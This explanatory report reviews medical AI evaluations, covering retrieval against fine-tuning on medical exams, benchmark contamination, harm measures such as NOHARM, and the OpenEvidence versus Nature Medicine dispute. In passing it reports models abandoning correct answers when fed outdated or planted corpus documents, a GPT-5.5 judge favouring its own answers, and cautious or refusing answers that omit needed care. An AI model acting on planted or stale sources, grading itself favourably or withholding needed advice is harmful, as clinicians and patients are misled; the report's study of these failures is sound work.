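A fair comparison uses the same base model and questions, and puts similar effort into each method. MIRAGE comes fairly close to this for retrieval and fine-tuning, because it tests both Llama 2 and Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with further medical training.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 with retrieval | Meditron 70B | Meditron with retrieval |
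|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 47.8% | 44.9% | 51.7% | 49.6% |
| MMLU, medical part | 57.4% | 54.6% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 42.6% | 43.1% | 46.7% | 52.7% |
| PubMedQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| BioASQ | 61.2% | 74.0% | 68.5% | 76.9% |
| Average | 50.2% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning helped more on the exams, and retrieval helped more on BioASQ. Retrieval added 3.1 points to the average of both models, so the two methods complemented each other. The methods were not equally well tuned, though, because 32 passages were too many for these models to read. Fewer passages might have improved the retrieval scores.

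OpenMedLM provides a similar comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. Maharjan and colleagues presented it as evidence that prompting can beat fine-tuning, because Yi 34B with Medprompt's techniques scored 72.6% on MedQA and Meditron scored 70.2%. But Yi is a different base model. The paper also has results for Llama 2 70B, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | Llama 2, plain prompt | Llama 2, similar examples and voting | Meditron, plain prompt | Meditron, its best prompt |
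|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 46.4% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| MMLU, medical part | 57.3% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 77.6% |
| MedMCQA | 41.1% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| PubMedQA | 53.4% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 81.6% |

Prompting Llama 2 achieved most of the gain from fine-tuning it, but Meditron, the fine-tuned version, scored highest on every test with its best prompt. The effort put into the two models was again unequal, because Llama 2's prompts used examples chosen for each question while Meditron's used random ones. Meditron's scores came from an earlier paper by its developers.

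The scores in the two tables are not comparable enough to rank retrieval against prompting. Meditron scored 65.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt in one paper, but 51.7% with step-by-step reasoning in MIRAGE. This gap of almost 14 points is larger than most of the differences between methods, and probably comes from different model versions or prompts.

*MRAG* shows how prompt design can distort a test of retrieval. GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 64.5% on MedQA when it answered directly, 66.3% when it reasoned first, and 67.3% when it also reviewed and revised its answer. Without retrieval, it scored 61.5% using the last method. Comparing direct answers with retrieval to revised answers without it would have shown a benefit of 3.0 points instead of 5.8.

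Newer tests suggest that fine-tuning can still help small and medium-sized models. In the HIV study, the medically tuned MedGemma 27B scored higher than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B on comprehension (3.96 against 3.63 out of 5), reasoning (3.87 against 3.51) and knowledge (4.38 against 3.94). Adding retrieval to MedGemma lowered all three scores slightly. In Buskila's 2026 test of 4-billion-parameter models, medical tuning also worked better than retrieval on exam questions.

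Medical tuning doesn't guarantee a better model. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, outscored the medical models Meditron 3 70B and Med42 70B on the HIV questions. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in age and general ability, so the result doesn't show that medical tuning failed.

Solved examples may add little once the model has the right text. In Kresevic and colleagues' hepatitis C test, adding 54 of them to a well-formatted guideline made no difference to accuracy.

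Few medical studies combine retrieval with fine-tuning. The scoping review *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems* found 326 records, but only seven studies met its criteria by December 2025. In the RAFT experiment, a model trained with distractors scored only 1.7 points higher on PubMedQA than one that used ordinary fine-tuning with retrieval.

Each of these comparisons leaves out at least one of the four methods. A team choosing among the methods should give each one the same base model, development questions and working time, then compare them all on questions not used during development.

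### When retrieval helps most

The balance of rescues and distractions depends on how accurate the model is without retrieval. If *a* is the model's accuracy alone, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *d* is the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. These rates are only an illustration.

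| Accuracy alone | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.0 | 3.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.8 | −3.3 |

The same search can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. At 95% accuracy, *r* has to be more than 19 times *d* for retrieval to improve the score. Stronger models are often harder to distract, so their real losses should be smaller than in this example.

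Retrieval is most useful where the model is likely to be wrong and the corpus is likely to be right:

- **Recent facts.** A strong model may already know the current metformin limit, but it would need retrieval for one set after its training.
- **Local protocols.** A hospital's own rules are usually absent from training data. The oral cancer test is the closest evidence, although that guideline is public.
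- **Rare details.** The result of a single study or the exact grade of a recommendation appears in few documents, so models recall it poorly. PubMedQA tests this kind of detail, which explains its large gains.
- **Smaller models.** They have more errors to correct but also use evidence less well. The three weaker models gained most in the oral cancer test, while the weakest models gained least in MIRAGE. A small model needs a short list of relevant passages.

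The search also has to find the right text. In the oral cancer study, DeepSeek scored 4.96 out of 5, with no hallucinations, when the researchers gave it the correct section of the guideline. A better search could bring a model close to a perfect score on questions that the guideline answers.

### Why exam scores now say little

According to figures that Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues cite, the best score on US licensing exam questions rose from 38.1% in 2021 to 95.8% in 2025. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on MedQA. Darwin was available only as a research preview at the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

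Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems have almost no room to improve. A model that scores 96% on MedQA gets about 51 of the 1,273 questions wrong. Even if retrieval corrected half of these errors and introduced no new ones, the score would rise by only 2 points. A score of 96% also has a margin of error of about 1 point either way, so small differences between leading systems are weak evidence that one is better.

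A perfect score also requires the model to match the answer key on every question, including any where the key is wrong or out of date. The answer key for a question from before 2016 might count a creatinine of 1.6 as a reason not to give a man metformin. A system that retrieved the current label could give a different answer and be marked wrong.

**Contamination**, a separate problem, occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. MedQA has been public since 2021, and its questions may also appear on study websites. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn that models may have seen such material in training. Outsiders can rarely check, because most companies don't publish their training data.

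Contamination can also hide the benefit of retrieval. Suppose a model would get 80% of exam questions right from its general medical knowledge, but scores 95% because it has memorised many of the answers. Retrieval might have raised the 80% to 88%, but it can add at most 5 points to the 95%. The model would not have memorised the answers to new questions from doctors, so retrieval might help much more with those than it did on the exam.

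Rewriting the questions helps somewhat. HIVMedQA turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, so the models had no options to recognise, though they could still have memorised the cases. Newly written questions are better, especially if the developers keep them private and replace them as medicine changes.

### What strong models gain

For strong models, retrieval most consistently reduces unsupported or incorrect details. In the oral cancer test, it cut the share of GPT-5's answers containing a hallucination from 28% to 4%. GPT-5's accuracy score was already about 4.2 out of 5 without retrieval and rose to 4.5 with it, a difference that could be chance. An answer can give the right treatment and still misstate how strongly the guideline recommends it, so removing that mistake may barely change a general accuracy score.

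Even older strong models gained little from retrieval on exam-style questions. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with retrieval on all three MIRAGE exams. In *MRAG*, GPT-4o gained 2.8 points on MedQA but lost a fraction of a point on the other two exams. In the Yale-led expert evaluation, GPT-4o gained nothing on MedQA, even after the researchers improved the search.

The models in these same-model comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since been released. The newer models have probably learned more of the published literature in training, so retrieval would add less on common questions. More training on public text would not supply a hospital's unpublished protocol or a patient's eGFR result from this morning, so retrieval should remain useful for both.

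## How these systems cause harm and how harm is measured

Exam scores give every wrong answer the same weight, whether it misstates the grade of a recommendation or recommends a dangerous drug. They also don't measure harm from omitted advice. A safety test has to weigh the severity of each error and check for errors that retrieval introduces or fails to remove.

### Superseded documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 official rules or recommendations that had later changed, 87 of them medical. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without retrieval, then added one short document with the old advice.

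Adding an outdated document to the prompt overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Better models are also susceptible. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

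These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see, because a real search often returns the current document as well. But the instruction resembles the strict one in the metformin prompt.

Adding a date to a passage has a limited effect. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt said when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. If an old metformin label has to stay searchable, its passages should therefore carry both their original date and a line such as "replaced in April 2016".

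Ranking newer documents higher also lowered the share of overturned answers, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. This worked only when the stored dates were accurate, and wrong dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

Zeng and colleagues found that even with the updated guideline in the prompt, 8.4% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, were clinically incorrect.

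### Retracted research

A journal may retract an article years after other sites have copied it, and the copies often carry no warning. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the retracted article. They also asked whether the article had been retracted and why.

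Microsoft Copilot included retracted articles in its overviews without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, a research tool, did so for 8. ChatGPT 5 did best on the full set of questions, answering all five correctly for 8 articles. OpenEvidence, which the team analysed separately, did so for 2 of 13. A tool could flag a retraction and still fail this test by giving the wrong reason for it, so how often a tool includes retracted articles without a warning is a better guide to the risk for a doctor.

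A clinical system should check every cited article against a current list of retractions rather than rely on the model's memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted articles without letting them search. The models wrongly identified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted.

### Guidelines that disagree

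Two current documents can conflict, as the US and European labels do on starting metformin at an eGFR of 38, and deleting old versions can't resolve that. If a search returns only one of the two, the user won't see the disagreement.

*ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that looks for such contradictions during retrieval. Its test covers ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion and has conflicting guidelines. The system scored 95.3%, 6.0 points more than a variant that put retrieval first. The score measures correct answers, so it is unclear how many harmful answers the system prevented.

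Recommendations also often conflict for patients with several diseases, because separate organisations write the guideline for each disease. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) argues that better retrieval is not enough to solve this problem. Its method converts each recommendation into a condition and an action, so that software can detect when two recommendations conflict for the same patient.

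### Evidence that does not fit the patient

Models make more mistakes when a guideline changes who should receive a treatment. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0% of responses when the guideline had added a recommendation, 10.6% when it had widened the group of eligible patients, and 9.2% when it had narrowed the group. Patients who no longer qualify could receive unnecessary or dangerous treatment because of the old advice.

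A citation can also be genuine and current but wrong for the patient, for example, when an answer cites the rule on continuing metformin for someone who has never taken it. A faithfulness score would not reflect this error.

### Patient data and planted documents

An accurate answer can still do harm if it discloses another patient's record. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, lists safeguards in Doximity Ask, a clinical search tool, including encryption, role-based access, a log of who looked at what, and separation between sessions. These controls are sensible, but listing them doesn't show how often records leak, so a hospital should test them itself.

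People can also plant false documents in a corpus, so a hospital should control who can add sources and check where each document came from.

### A test for each failure

Ordinary test questions rarely trigger these failures, so a team has to create the conditions for each one:

| Failure | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded source | Ask the same question with no document, the old one, the current one and both | A correct answer becomes wrong |
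| Retracted source | Put known retracted articles in a test corpus | It cites one without a warning |
| Conflicting guidelines | Supply the US and European metformin labels | It gives one rule without naming the country |
| Wrong population, or a citation that does not apply | Change one fact, such as "starting" to "continuing" | The advice stays the same when it should change |
| Missing advice | Have clinicians list the necessary actions beforehand | It leaves out an important one |
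| Disclosure of patient data | Add invented patients, then ask about them from an account without access | Any of their details appear |

### How NOHARM scores missing advice

Missing advice is easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be correct. Suppose the metformin patient's record also shows a potassium level of 6.8, which can stop the heart. A search for metformin and kidney function may return nothing about potassium, and the model may answer only the question about the drug.

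*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores both harmful recommendations and omissions. The team, mostly from Stanford and Harvard, published a heavily revised version in July 2026. Both versions use 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions for them, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action, for a total of 12,747 annotations, judging whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious it would be to take a wrong action or omit a right one.

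In the July 2026 version, a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. An LLM judge compares each answer with the list of actions. Here is how the scoring might work for the metformin patient, with invented ratings:

| Appropriate action | Harm if omitted | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the high potassium today | Severe | 24 | No |
| Choose a diabetes drug that suits the kidneys | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
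| Repeat the kidney test in three months | Mild | 1 | Yes |

Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer includes, here (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1) = 27%. Precision falls when an answer recommends inappropriate actions. This one recommends none, so its precision is 100%. The main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.27 / 1.27 = 43%

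If all three actions counted equally, recall would be 67% and F1 would be 80%, which would make a dangerous answer look fairly good.

### Retrieval tools against general models

In the July 2026 version, the best system had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

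The first version suggests why a cautious style can be unsafe. OpenAI's models tended to avoid recommendations of uncertain value but had lower median scores for safety and completeness than the other models.

Retrieval-based tools did much better against general models in the revised version:

| | First version (2025) | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tools tested | AMBOSS LiSA and Glass Health | The same two, Doximity Ask and OpenEvidence |
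| Main score | Average of safety, completeness and restraint (harmonic mean) | F1 weighted by severity |
| AMBOSS LiSA's score | 62.3% | 86.15% |
| Ranking | Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.9%) came between AMBOSS and Glass Health (59%) | The four tools had the lowest rates of severe error |

The first version's scores come from Advisory Board (2026), and AMBOSS's newer score comes from the company's own announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026). The formula changed between versions, so the rise from 62.3% to 86.15% is not evidence that AMBOSS improved. AMBOSS also advertises its first place in the July version, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four tools.

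The July version compares finished products, which also have their own instructions and choice of model, so the retrieval tools' lead may not come from retrieval. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations, the general models' scores rose and the retrieval tools' scores fell. Part of the tools' lead may therefore exist because their makers had already tuned them to give thorough advice. Still, the tools as a group outscored the four best general models with every prompt.

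The July version also includes ten altered copies of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. Every system scored lower on these copies, though the retrieval tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. A good system has to ignore such changes while still responding to details that matter, such as whether the patient already takes metformin.

The harm rates apply to written advice on selected, mostly non-urgent cases and do not estimate how often patients would be hurt. The ranking may depend on the test. A study by NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, which TechTarget reported, ranked general models above clinical tools on three other sets of questions.

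### Physicians working with AI

The July 2026 version of NOHARM includes a randomised study of 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource. The team scored all 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

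Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it.

Physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. They messaged GPT-5.4 on 222 cases, averaging only 1.8 messages per case, and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. The team calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved separately.

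This suggests that a safer model won't fully protect patients if doctors overlook its advice. But complete written plans score higher, and a physician may leave out a minor step to save time. GPT-5.4 is also a general model, so the study does not test whether a retrieval tool would help physicians more.

In the same version's tests, review by a different model raised the score by 2.6 points more than a model's review of its own answer did.

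### The OpenEvidence triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence on 960 prompts based on 30 clinical scenarios. It compared the results with those from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, on the same prompts.

| Error | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
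|---|---|---|
| Recommending care that was not urgent enough for an emergency | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Recommending more care than necessary for a patient who could stay at home | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies, but it recommended unnecessary care for most patients with minor problems. When the prompt included objective clinical data, OpenEvidence missed no emergencies, compared with 25% when the prompt described only symptoms. The share of patients who could have stayed home but were advised to seek care also fell, from 78.7% to 57.8%.

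OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency for 65 prompts, all of which involved patients with non-urgent problems and described only their symptoms. The reported accuracy of 71.3% covers the 449 clear cases that received a recommendation. If the other 31 clear cases counted as failures, accuracy would be about 67%. A refusal may be reasonable when the prompt lacks the necessary facts, so reporting refusals separately is best.

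The result for emergencies probably rests on very few scenarios. The percentages match 8 and 33 out of 64 prompts, which would be two scenarios, each written in two ways and repeated under 16 conditions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* names two emergencies that the assistant missed, diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure. Clinicians also wrote all the prompts, while real patients often describe symptoms vaguely or leave out important ones. Because the two products differ in much more than retrieval, the test can't establish why OpenEvidence missed fewer emergencies.

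### Whether prompting, fine-tuning or retrieval is safer

**Harmful advice.** Prompting has helped slightly. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence, the share of clinically correct responses rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Retrieval can improve or worsen advice, since models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests followed current documents 97% to 100% of the time but often followed outdated ones too.

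The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. With the updated guideline in the prompt, the medically trained MedGemma 27B gave clinically correct responses 82.6% of the time, and the general Gemma 3 12B did so 86.0% of the time. The models differ in size, so the gap may not come from medical training. In the LoRA experiment on single medical facts, training also made many answers to unrelated questions wrong, but the researchers did not grade how dangerous the new errors were.

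In the HIV study, retrieval led models to decline some questions that the guidelines did not cover. The OpenEvidence test can't separate retrieval's effect on refusals from that of the product's other instructions. Fine-tuning could make refusals rarer if, as in RAFT, the training examples reward an answer even when no passage supports it, but the RAFT results do not include a refusal rate.

Retrieval has the strongest evidence for reducing unsupported statements. In the oral cancer study, it reduced hallucinations in all five models under the same system prompt. In the Yale-led evaluation, slightly fewer answers were fully factual with retrieval, but the search returned mostly irrelevant passages. Prompting can improve citations, and fine-tuning on new facts has increased hallucinations in tests outside medicine.

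None of these studies compares all three methods on harmful advice using the same base model. A team could make that comparison by testing one model with a plain prompt, with better instructions, after fine-tuning and with retrieval, then weighting the errors by severity. It should count refusals separately for questions that the corpus can and can't answer, because refusing is correct when the evidence is missing but withholds useful advice when the evidence is there.

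## Clinical products compared and used in practice

Many doctors use retrieval through a product built outside their hospital. In the United States, the best known is OpenEvidence, which searches medical literature and answers with citations. It grew by giving doctors free access and selling advertising, as Palmer (2026) explains in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Its competitors include Doximity Ask and UpToDate Expert AI, owned by the publisher Wolters Kluwer.

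### Who asks, and what they ask

In October 2026, JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use such a product. The study covered about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Over that period, the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

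Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were the heaviest users, measured by questions per month. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce, with a use ratio of 2.54. Residents and fellows, who are still training in a specialty, came next at 1.84.

The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis for 13.9%, so the metformin question is more typical of real use than a question about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the study, points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions. It is therefore much less certain how reliable these tools are on treatments and doses.

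Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of illness. A doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher has an agreement to supply the company with content, as AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports. The study had federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, changed care or improved patients' outcomes. About 90% of users return from one month to the next, which is good evidence that doctors find the product useful, but only weak evidence of its accuracy.

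### The Nature Medicine comparison

In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions. The earlier one appeared in Nature Medicine on June 12, from a team at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. It used 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 real queries from physicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the two public tests:

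| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Some of the gaps on MedQA are small; Claude, for example, answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, with at least 14 points between OpenEvidence and each general model.

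The 100 real queries came from NYU physicians who had used the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three clinicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on most individual questions as well as on average. The two clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

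An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only the two public tests. The general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, led in that version too. The team added the real queries after peer reviewers warned that general models might have learned the public tests' answers in training.

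### Real-POCQi

Three days after the Nature Medicine paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group to run a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their benchmark, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy.

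In all, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them. The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
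| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence still led in several further checks. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8 among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among those without one. It was still 17.2 when OpenEvidence gave the shorter answer. It fell to 9.6 when counting only answers that physicians called "much better" or "much worse".

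These numbers measure preference more than verified accuracy. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five criteria. Those who rated the same pair often disagreed, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on ease of verification. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in only 38.1% of their comparisons of the two. In the rest, they saw no difference or preferred Claude.

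The table's scores for sources are odd because the physicians saw the answers without citations and could judge sources only from what the text mentioned. Among physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's win differences for source quality and ease of verification rose to about 59 and 60, but the citations may also have revealed which system wrote the answer.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

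| | Nature Medicine | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | NYU's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Raters of real queries | 12 clinicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Score each answer alone on a four-point scale | Choose between two answers on a five-point scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification, completeness |
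| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to clinical tools | Researchers typed in each question | Software sent the questions |
| Web search in general models | Not given in press accounts | On |
| Company involvement | None reported | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians |
| Published data | Rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

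Each study took its real queries from a product it tested or a closely related one. That could favour the product, because doctors learn what a tool is good at and ask it questions that suit it. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the Nature Medicine paper, told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen examples in Feng and colleagues' paper are each one sentence or less, so length may not be the main difference.

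Both studies also used questions from HealthBench, which allow a better comparison. In the Nature Medicine study, a panel of three AI models graded the answers, and OpenEvidence came well behind. In Real-POCQi, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence had a win difference of 14.1 for accuracy. The source of the real queries therefore can't explain the whole reversal. The grading method probably contributed, although most of the general models had also changed between the studies.

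Feng and colleagues tested AI grading by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three judges' combined rankings had a correlation of −0.07 with the physicians' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is a reason to distrust small differences in the HealthBench scores. However, the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading doesn't always rank it below other products.

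Real-POCQi has its own weakness in who took part, since OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Anupam Jena, one of the authors, was also the corresponding author of the JAMA study, which three OpenEvidence employees co-authored.

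### The companies' objections

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence wrote to Nature Medicine's editors with two main complaints and demanded a retraction and a public apology.

*Benchmark bickering*, by Kucharski, describes OpenEvidence's argument that contamination makes common benchmark questions unreliable. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, said it had chosen not to train on the test answers. Contamination is a fair objection to the MedQA and HealthBench scores, but it does not apply to the 100 NYU queries, which had never been public and on which the general models also led.

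The company's argument is less convincing because outsiders can't check how its Darwin model got a perfect MedQA score. Bruce reported that score alongside the launch of three new OpenEvidence models for clinicians, so neither June study tested the company's latest products.

OpenEvidence's other complaint was that the NYU researchers had a conflict of interest. It claimed that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper came after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the institution's and journal's rules. Spichak reports that the team submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, but doesn't say when the company refused access, so the dates don't settle the dispute.

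Wolters Kluwer objected that the study used a small sample of real queries that others could not reproduce and lacked a rigorous reference standard. Peter Bonis, its chief medical officer for health, also argued that AI graders give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, researchers not involved in the study, found the real queries its most convincing part. Ghassemi cautioned that broad ratings favour general models because these models write more fluently.

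### Why neither study isolates retrieval

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI differ from the general models in their documents, instructions and answer format, and perhaps in the underlying language model. The companies don't publish their base models or system designs. If one product performs better, any of these differences could be the reason.

In Real-POCQi, all three general models could search the web, so the study compared one retrieval system with three others. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, but gave the general models little medical prompting. In the Nature Medicine study, Google's AI Overview also drew on search results and did no better than the clinical tools.

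To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers would have to run OpenEvidence's model with its search off and then on, keeping everything else the same. A third run with an ordinary web search would show how much the company's choice of documents adds. Only the company can arrange these tests at present. NOHARM also compared finished products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either.

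Comparing whole systems is still useful for a hospital choosing between products. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. That division is sensible, but neither study tested it.

### Evidence from patient care

Most studies of OpenEvidence have been small. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that searched up to January 2026, found only 11 studies. The product did best on structured questions that guidelines answer, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. It often reinforced what the doctor had already decided. This may reassure a doctor whose decision was right, but it can't improve care unless the added confidence leads to better treatment.

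*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. None was confirmed as invented, a great improvement on the early systems. The study did not test whether the references supported the claims, and the systematic review found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate.

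The best randomised evidence on patients comes from a trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use the electronic record with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

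| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The estimate favours AI only after adjustment, since the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the assistance and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

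The trial is only indirect evidence about retrieval, because its abstract describes assistance from a language model and does not mention a document search. Clinics in Kenya also differ from US hospitals in their staff, patients and access to specialists.

Such trials have to be very large because treatment failures are rare. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients. The product would probably have changed by the time the trial finished.

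Other randomised evidence does not involve real patients. In the NOHARM study, physicians with AI wrote better plans for written cases. When they could choose any resource, they chose OpenEvidence more often than all other AI chatbots combined, according to an OpenEvidence press release. This measures popularity, and many physicians may have chosen it because they already used it.

Oermann and Nadler disagree about the Nature Medicine paper but have similar ideas for better research. Oermann suggests tracking the patients of doctors with and without access to these tools. Nadler suggests comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that adopted different tools largely by chance. These comparisons could mislead because hospitals that adopt AI early may differ in many other ways that affect patients.

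### What US guidance requires

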